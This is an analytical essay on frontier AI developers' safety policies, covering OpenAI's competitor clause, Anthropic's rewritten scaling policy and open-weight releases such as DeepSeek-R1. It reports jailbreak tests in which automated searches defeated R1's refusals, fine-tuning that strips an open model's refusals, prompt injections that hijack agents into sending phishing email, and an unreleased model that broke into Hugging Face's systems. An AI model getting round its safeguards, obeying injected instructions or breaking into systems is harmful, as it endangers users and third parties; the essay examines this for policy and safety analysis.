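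OpenAI also promises to share information showing that it remains more protective, but does not say with whom. Publishing everything may be unwise because some details would help attackers, but an independent tester could examine both products in private and publish only the conclusion. The framework provides for outside testing of OpenAI's own safeguards in some circumstances, but the clause does not require such testing for this comparison.

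### How far "more protective" allows a developer to fall

The clause doesn't require OpenAI to be more protective than the developer it cites by any minimum margin. If a rival's model refused 59% of OpenAI's hacking jailbreaks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, OpenAI could let Astra's refusal rate fall from 91.5% to 60% and still be more protective than the rival on that measure. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded would rise almost fivefold, from 8.5% to 40%.

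There is also no obvious way to rank two companies whose strengths differ. If A has better refusals and B has better identity checks, each can truthfully claim to be more protective in some respect and cite the other's weakness. OpenAI could fix this by promising to match the rival on every kind of safeguard and beat it on at least one.

An example with three firms shows what happens when every firm follows such a clause. On a scale from 0 to 10, firm A's safeguards start at 9, firm B's at 8, and those of firm C, a newcomer, at 5. All three have OpenAI's clause in their policies. A firm that relaxes its safeguards cites a rival and stops half a point above its estimate of that rival's score. Attackers use the product with the weakest safeguards.

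| Move | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.3 |
| B cites C | 9 | 5.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| A cites B | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| A cites C, which it places at 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| B cites A, which it places at 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| C cites B, which it places at 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

When B cites C and A cites B, the firms measure one another correctly, and each announces what it is doing and stays above the firm it cites. Overall risk does not change, because the attackers were already using C. The average safeguard level still falls from 7.3 to 5.5, where the decline almost stops because C has no weaker firm to cite and the others cannot go below C. When measurement is accurate, the clause lets the other firms weaken their safeguards to just above the weakest firm's level, but no further.

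In the remaining moves, each firm underestimates its rival by one point, perhaps because it cannot see the rival's monitoring. Each firm believes it has stayed ahead of the firm it cites but lands half a point below it. Overall risk now rises, although no firm's own assessment shows it, and C can cite B even though C was the weakest to begin with. Another round of the same mistakes would leave the firms at 3, 2.5 and 2.

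A larger required gap would stop this. If every firm had to stay two points above its measurement of the rival's level, a one-point underestimate would still leave it one point above the rival's true level. The gap must exceed the likely error, so a clause needs a large gap when it covers safeguards that outsiders measure inaccurately.

It is also unclear whether the clause requires developers to restore their safeguards when a rival strengthens its own. Suppose the two accurate moves have left A at 6 and B at 5.5, and C then raises its safeguards to 9 after an embarrassing incident. OpenAI promises to "keep" its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which suggests a continuing duty. On that reading, B must either exceed 9 or give up its adjustment and return to 8, and A, which relied on B, must then tighten its safeguards too. But if the conditions apply only on the day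 of the adjustment, A and B can keep their weaker safeguards. Either reading is possible because OpenAI has set no expiry date or review schedule for an adjustment.

### The critics and the case for an open clause

Critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He was talking about the industry as a whole and did not discuss the three conditions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing OpenAI says about AI safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions.

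Others had mixed views of the new framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular use. But he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document, which it did not strictly have to do. Bogen found it useful that companies explained their thinking openly, but worried that they would stop prioritizing certain risks just as their models came closer to posing them.

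Marcus is right that OpenAI's promise now depends partly on what other companies do. But an unconditional promise is no firmer if the company would break it under pressure. The best argument for the clause is that OpenAI might well weaken its safeguards anyway if a rival undercut it, and the public is better off knowing this in advance. The conditions also help employees who oppose weakening a safeguard, because they can ask to see the evidence about the rival and the assessment of overall risk, and can object if either is missing.

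The clause might even discourage a rival from weakening its safeguards first. Suppose B has the clause, and its rival A expects that dropping a safeguard would win it $100 million of business from B but lose it $40 million through bad publicity. A gains $60 million if B keeps its own safeguard, but loses $20 million if B drops it too and wins back $80 million of the business. A would therefore do better to keep its safeguard, provided it believed B would follow.

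This deterrent is probably weak. OpenAI has written only that it "could" adjust its safeguards, and they must remain more protective than the rival's, so the rival would keep some of its advantage. A developer that gives its model away, or sells to different customers, may not care what OpenAI does. A firm that regards safeguards as a nuisance might be glad if OpenAI weakened its own.

Instead of including the clause or leaving the matter unaddressed, OpenAI could have explicitly ruled out an exception for rivals' releases. It would then have to amend its framework before weakening a safeguard. Critics could compare the old text with the new, and the company would have to defend the change in policy. With the clause in place, OpenAI can weaken a safeguard and truthfully say that it is following its policy.

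However, having to amend the framework is not much of a barrier, because OpenAI's leadership approves amendments by the same process as other decisions. In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework, without relying on any rival's release. It said that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions at the level of society.

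This seems a more serious weakness than the vague wording. The conditions in section 4.3 bind OpenAI only when it chooses to use that section. If a rival's release made a safeguard seem too burdensome, OpenAI could rewrite the requirement and avoid both the assessment of overall risk and the promise to stay ahead. The open clause is better than silent relaxation, but it would be much more useful if OpenAI applied the same conditions to any amendment it makes because of a rival.

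### Policies without such a clause

A rival's release can affect a developer's safeguards even if the developer's policy contains no explicit exception. For example, Meta's old "uniquely enable" test, read literally, let a rival's release take a Meta model out of the dangerous category without requiring Meta to compare its safeguards with the rival's or announce an adjustment. The test could have been more permissive than OpenAI's clause, although it looked like a technical definition.

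Developers can also respond to a rival by changing the policy itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates as a common feature of these frameworks. A policy that never mentions competitors may therefore be just as easy to weaken as one that does. Anthropic's policy had an escape clause in February 2026, but the company rewrote the policy instead of using the clause.

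OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which makes no exception for rivals' releases. Published in May 2026, it sets out how the company complies with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model without further measures if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and its assessments may draw on "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models".

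Some of the risk tiers in that document are also defined relative to what is available elsewhere. The lowest tier for hacking includes models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources", without specifying a date. If a powerful open-weight model one day counted as a publicly available resource, a similar model from OpenAI could seem to belong in the lowest tier. The tier for giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so a rival's release could not shift it in the same way.

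OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has stricter disclosure rules than section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI must publish material changes to the newer document, with a justification, within 30 days. But if OpenAI invoked section 4.3, it would be applying the Preparedness Framework as written, and it might not need to change the Frontier Governance Framework at all. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The 30-day rule is least likely to cover a relaxation of those extra practices.

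### The clause in practice

OpenAI appears never to have invoked its clause. It has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so the lack of an announcement is reasonably good evidence that it hasn't made one, but this doesn't show how rivals' models have influenced decisions under section 4.2.

OpenAI's public record in 2026 suggests that it has strengthened its safeguards. In February it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it says it has strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since. In August, after preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

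Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down anyway, though it might have argued that there was little point while its main competitor carried on. This was not a real test of the clause, because OpenAI may have had no grounds to invoke it. A company that keeps training behind safeguards it considers adequate does not obviously lack "comparable safeguards".

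OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, justifies the model's release by the company's own protections, such as stricter isolation of its systems and monitoring of the model's reasoning. It does not cite a rival's model as a reason to accept weaker safeguards, so Astra's release did not test these clauses either.

By then OpenAI had decided to replace the framework. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, after the finding about Astra and an incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates to December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. The competitor clause was added later.

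In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it later classified and released Astra under the existing framework.

OpenAI's August announcement describes an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, with tighter monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. It does not mention the competitor clause. But at a briefing that day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That could mean either helping others defend themselves or deciding how OpenAI should respond to a careless competitor.

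The work was still unfinished on 28 September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify such practices. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release. OpenAI does not appear to have released a replacement for the Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 clause presumably still stands.

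OpenAI has more reason to use the clause now than when it wrote it in April 2025. It had no Critical models then, but it now sells one, Astra. Monitoring Astra takes a good deal of computing power, and the safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If a competitor released a model that matched Astra's hacking abilities without comparable protections, that would trigger the clause, and OpenAI would have to decide which safeguards it could drop without adding to the danger.

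## Anthropic's change from unconditional to competitor-contingent promises

OpenAI added an exception tied to rivals' conduct but otherwise kept its framework. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and its most demanding promises are now competitor-contingent commitments, which bind it only if its rivals meet stated conditions. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and many people believed it would do so whatever its rivals did.

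### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with higher levels for more capable models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central promise, which was "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

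That version had a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, if AI could help stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak filters would not have qualified.

Anthropic widened the exception in version 2, in October 2024. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that the risk it added would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. It promised to stay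 more protective than the rival, which Anthropic had not done, but did not promise to lobby for regulation.

As late as May 2025, Anthropic introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the exception had made all the company's commitments conditional in principle. The word "unconditional" therefore describes how people understood the promise more accurately than it describes the text.

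### What version 3.0 separated

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has listed two sets of measures for each capability threshold. The first is what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which it says it "cannot commit" to following alone.

Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ most for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results. It recommends that the industry go much further, with each developer making a strong argument that nobody, from state-backed hackers to the company's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the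 models have not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan is mostly a list of activities, and a company can complete all of them while the risk remains high.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters, access controls and security for model weights. But it moved a stricter security standard, meant to stop states from stealing the weights, into the recommendations for the industry. It also withdrew the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called that withdrawal the biggest change in version 3.

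Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its baseline. It used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not adopt similar measures. Now it starts from a lower level and adds stronger measures if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because the weaker safeguards now stay in place by default, as the stronger ones did under the old policy.

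Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end. Governments had also acted slowly. Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to make compliance easy, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

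Williams and Freund add another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very burdensome safeguards or a pause.

### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

In the policy itself, Anthropic justifies the change with an argument about competition:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
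2. A careful developer that pauses alone loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the others.
3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
4. So an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe.

One developer can account for a large share of the total risk, even though the total depends on every developer. Loss-of-control risks roughly add up across developers. If a year's pause cut the chance of a disaster from Anthropic's own systems from 3% to 1%, it would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from everyone else by more than about two percentage points. Anthropic does not estimate either change in its policy, so readers cannot tell which is larger. Its argument is stronger for misuse, since attackers can switch to a rival's model.

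How much influence a developer loses by pausing probably depends on how long it pauses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if the company stopped while others went ahead, it would "most likely lose relevance". But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that isn't the leader can still pull others towards better practices, though less powerfully. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next model. Investors evidently did not expect a short delay to ruin the company.

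A long pause could do a company much more harm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing as describing a business that will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. A company that stopped for a year would give up that advantage. It could continue safety research on its existing models, but these would increasingly differ from the ones its competitors were building.

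A pause might also increase a company's influence for a while. Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that it took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They think people would react less strongly if a company published a report calling the risk unacceptable but still justifying a release.

If Anthropic paused, the lead would pass to the next-fastest company, which might be about as careful as Anthropic. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its own training in August 2026. The claim that the weakest developers would set the pace confuses carelessness with speed, because a careless company two years behind the leaders does not set the pace. Supporting the claim requires a specific forecast of who would take the lead and how much worse their safeguards would be.

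It also leaves out the harm Anthropic may do by staying in the race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, November 2026) reported an independent group's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so Anthropic was itself helping to set the pace.

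Anthropic concludes only that a pause "could" make the world less safe, and one plausible case is enough to establish that. Such a case justifies an exception to the promise, and Anthropic had already written that exception into version 2. To justify replacing the promise altogether, Anthropic would have to show that pausing while its competitors continued would usually do more harm than good, or rely on its other reasons, such as the ambiguous tests and the impossible security standards.

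### An answer to a reset, or preparation for one?

Anthropic described a world in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones go ahead, then wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". But it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic kept the quoted sentence in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

If Anthropic rewrote its promises in response to a lowered standard, another developer must have lowered it first, but Anthropic does not name one. In its February announcement, it credited OpenAI and Google DeepMind with adopting broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own.

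Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalled that many staff could read early discussions of something like version 3 in January 2025. OpenAI published its competitor clause that April, so Anthropic's idea cannot have come from the clause. The clause could still have affected the final decision, because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's board approved the changes only shortly before they were published.

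Perhaps Anthropic was reacting to rivals who had never matched its promises. Thomas cites "somewhat limited substantive uptake at other companies" as one reason such promises did not become law. Kaplan told *TIME* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Such a reaction could still count as a reset, but Kaplan described only general competitive pressure. Without a named rival and safeguard, outsiders cannot check whether that pressure caused the change.

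The rewrite therefore looks mainly like preparation for a reset, but it could still do harm. The exception in version 2 applied only when a rival was careless. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross such thresholds first, even where doing so adds more than a small amount of risk. If other companies follow, Anthropic will have started the decline in standards that it was preparing for.

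Anthropic still had a good reason to rewrite its promises early. If it had waited until it had a dangerous model ready to sell, the rewrite would have looked like an excuse for releasing that model. Mowshowitz thinks the company broke its promises, but he also thinks it was right to admit this in advance.

### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Anthropic set out its competitor-contingent commitments in an appendix to version 3.0. Anthropic calls them "necessarily high-level and limited" and warns that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Two of the three apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

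If Anthropic has built a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and needs ten months to build the safeguards. If its rivals keep advancing, the duty will lapse after six months at most, with at least four months of work left.

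Anthropic must match or exceed its competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge, if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to building one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay until it does so. The condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If there were four, all of them safe, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have the evidence for all four only about 41% of the time.

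Under **general upleveling**, if Anthropic has strong evidence that a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it must make "a significant effort" to meet or exceed that standard. It need not delay anything to do so. The commitment can apply today because the model does not have to be highly capable. OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, allowing OpenAI to lower its standard if one rival is lax. Because of the limit on cost, Anthropic's commitment does not cover safeguards that are expensive for everyone, which are the ones competition is most likely to weaken.

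The two commitments to delay may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US regulators it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Both statements can be true because Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. It meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

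The doubling test measures progress across many models, while the appendix applies to individual "highly capable" ones, so it is unclear which model, if any, now qualifies. If Anthropic expects to develop one soon, the duty for a leader could already apply under the phrase "will imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no rival is close. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

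Version 3.4 appears to be the latest version of the policy. When Zinner checked Anthropic's policy page in mid-November, the newest entry was the August risk report.

### When a close rival is careless

The commitments do not cover the case that prompted the rewrite. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, two competitors are close behind, and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and not all of its competitors are safe, so neither duty to delay applies.

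| Competitors when Anthropic has a highly capable model | Anthropic's duty to delay |
|---|---|
| Clearly none close | Until it can argue that risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Some close, all clearly well protected | Until it matches their protection |
| Some close, at least one lax | None |
| Some close, their protection unclear | None |

One lax company can therefore release Anthropic from its duty to match several careful ones. In the case with two competitors, Anthropic could have much weaker protection than the better-protected one and still have no duty to delay its model's release. It would have to try to copy any better safeguard that was cheap enough, but could release the model in the meantime.

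Anthropic would still have its unilateral plans and its duty to report. If it judged the industry-wide risk to be high and relied partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it would have to compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it had done to encourage regulation, however little that was. Under version 2, it had promised to invest significantly in encouraging regulation.

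In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause even when the appendix did not require it to. It explained that it had always been free to do so and that the new wording did not significantly change the policy. In the current text, the company goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, so an employee who wanted a pause could quote it but could not show that a decision to go ahead had broken it.

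Anthropic did pause within the year. On 30 November it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that he could extend the six-week delay if he was not satisfied by January. The episode is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes wait without a promise forcing it to, but weaker evidence about whether it would pause if that meant losing its position. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice. A six-week pause during which the share price rose hardly settles whether he was.

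### Broken trust

Critics objected most strongly that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it did not keep. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When one critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that the company had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to advocate voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

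Anthropic had always said that it could revise the policy, which is a partial defence. Thomas still accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that what the company wrote and what its employees said in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and was glad it was dropped, but still wanted Anthropic to answer for breaking its promise.

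The loss of trust also affects the new commitments, because a promise to match careful rivals can encourage them only if they expect Anthropic to keep it. But the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can propose removing the appendix, and the board can approve the removal after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic should say it is "intending" to do these things, not "committed" to them.

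Williams and Freund reply that it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a promise it would break under pressure. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. There is some evidence that the company can keep its more modest promises. In February it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to hold back a product.

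The rewrite could also give other companies the excuse that Williams and Freund feared, since many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Mowshowitz expects the change to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to embolden those who want to go ahead regardless. Williams and Freund hope that other companies will also copy the new reports and safety goals, but companies that copy the weaker promise are not obliged to copy these as well.

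### Who decides whether the conditions apply

Anthropic itself judges whether it leads, whether its rivals are safe and whether its argument is strong enough. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework". The result can depend on small differences. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by less than the factor of two that defines the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the private version of the report.

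Anthropic answers this objection by publishing more and letting outsiders check it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned AI into separate claims, so that critics can challenge each one, and openly qualifies some of the weaker ones. For example, it says only that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", a doubt that a single verdict that the models were safe would have hidden.

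A developer can publish a report and still release the model. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

External review makes the reports more credible. Anthropic must obtain a review when a report covers highly capable models and omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. In April, with version 3.2, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews in other cases and gave it the power to approve the reviewers. In July, with version 3.4, Anthropic weakened an internal check by promising to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The rest see a version with a few redactions.

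METR's work in the autumn of 2026 shows that outside reviewers can publicly disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although it based this on the models it expected to build.

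Competition also limits this check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, since publishing research methods could help a careless rival catch up. But the redactions prevent the public and Anthropic's competitors from seeing much of the evidence needed to judge whether its promises to delay apply.

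## DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight releases

An open-weight release is the hardest kind of baseline reset to reverse, because a developer cannot restore a relaxed filter once it has published the model's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could do so quickly. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It refused very little when outsiders tested it. American developers responded to R1, but the evidence that they changed their release plans is stronger than the evidence that they weakened their safeguards.

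### Why nobody can recall an open model

People who have downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its developer later decides. If DeepSeek published a safer R1, nobody would have to switch to it. A new law could stop the next release and make the old weights harder to find, but it would not remove them from private computers.

Users can also train the safeguards away. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers gave the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, some extra training to stop it refusing requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers also cite several "uncensored" versions of other open models, including R1, that people had already published.

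The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model. CAISI warns that people who host the model themselves can get around its refusals, however well those refusals hold up against trick questions. The most important safeguards for an open model therefore come before release, when the developer decides what to leave out of the training data and tests what an altered version could do.

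If attackers use whichever system helps them most, an open model with weak refusals sets a minimum level of misuse risk that no other company can reduce by strengthening its own safeguards.

### What DeepSeek published

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before it answers. The full version has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek also released much smaller versions that need less computing power. According to the technology company Cisco, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, coding and science, and reportedly cost only about $6 million to train.

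R1 was not unusually close to the frontier for an open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days from the market release of the first closed model with at least the same score to the public release of the open model's weights. R1 was 130 days behind, while Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released six months earlier, was only 71 days behind.

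DeepSeek discusses R1's safety in its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but appears to have added the discussion after releasing the model. The company rates R1's built-in safety as "moderate", comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It concedes that people can trick the model into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It says a separate "risk control system" makes the model much safer, but that system is not part of the weights, so anyone who runs R1 themselves has to do without it or build a replacement.

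### How often R1 refused

On 31 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the most widely reported test of R1. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful tasks, and used an automatic method to search for wordings that would get past the model's refusals. They succeeded on all 50 requests, at a total cost of less than $50.

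SecurityWeek lists the six models the researchers tested. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time against o1 and 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But the rate was 96% against Llama 3.1, as Futurism noted, and a reader commenting on Cisco's post put it at 86% for OpenAI's chatbot.

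The test used only 50 requests, enough to clearly separate R1 from o1 but not from Llama, which failed 48 times. A difference of two could easily be chance. This affects who can be said to have moved first, because Meta had already published a model that was about as easy to misuse and closer to the frontier of its day. R1 was the first prominent open *reasoning* model with this level of protection, but not the first open model with it.

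Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test cannot support that explanation, because the researchers did not compare models that differed only in training method. Llama's result also counts against it, since Meta had not used those methods. Another reader suggested that DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into refusals. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since it sells security tools for AI systems and its post urged companies to use third-party protection.

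In September 2025, CAISI ran a broader evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests and the American models with 5 to 12%. GovConExec gives figures of 94% and 8%, perhaps because it describes a different selection of the models. It adds that hidden instructions from outsiders were 12 times as likely to hijack agents running on DeepSeek's models as American ones, for example by getting them to send phishing emails.

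The comparison was slightly uneven. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from the published weights, without any filters that DeepSeek puts around its own service, and outsiders cannot run GPT-5 or Opus 4 in that way. But gpt-oss is also an open-weight model. If the range of 5 to 12% includes it, a developer can publish weights and still train the model to resist ordinary jailbreaks, although people could remove that resistance by retraining the model.

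CAISI is a government body comparing its own country's products with a foreign rival's, so its findings should be checked against other sources. Cisco had found much the same about R1 eight months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a notice from CAISI's parent agency, describes DeepSeek as lagging in performance, cost, security and adoption. But downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, according to GovConExec, so weak refusals had evidently not driven users away.

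### Failing to refuse and enabling severe harm

A model can answer every harmful request and still be of little use to someone planning a mass attack. HarmBench covers harassment, misinformation and copyright violations as well as chemical weapons and cybercrime. Cisco's researchers measured only whether R1 complied, and a compliant answer may be wrong or no better than what a search engine would find. R1's failure on every prompt shows that its refusals did almost nothing to stop a determined user, but finding out how much harm that allowed requires measuring what the model can do.

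Wallace and colleagues found that R1-0528 scored a few points below OpenAI's o3 on a set of biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, even though R1-0528 had access to the web. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology, so the help that R1's safeguards failed to block was probably not yet the kind that OpenAI thinks requires its strongest safeguards. However, OpenAI did not train R1-0528 to be as harmful as possible, and an attacker who did so might have got more help from it.

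By the summer of 2026 some open models combined weak refusals with much more dangerous abilities. The British and American governments tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small and weakly defended businesses by itself, once someone had directed it and given it initial access. The 2025 refusal tests could not measure this kind of capability.

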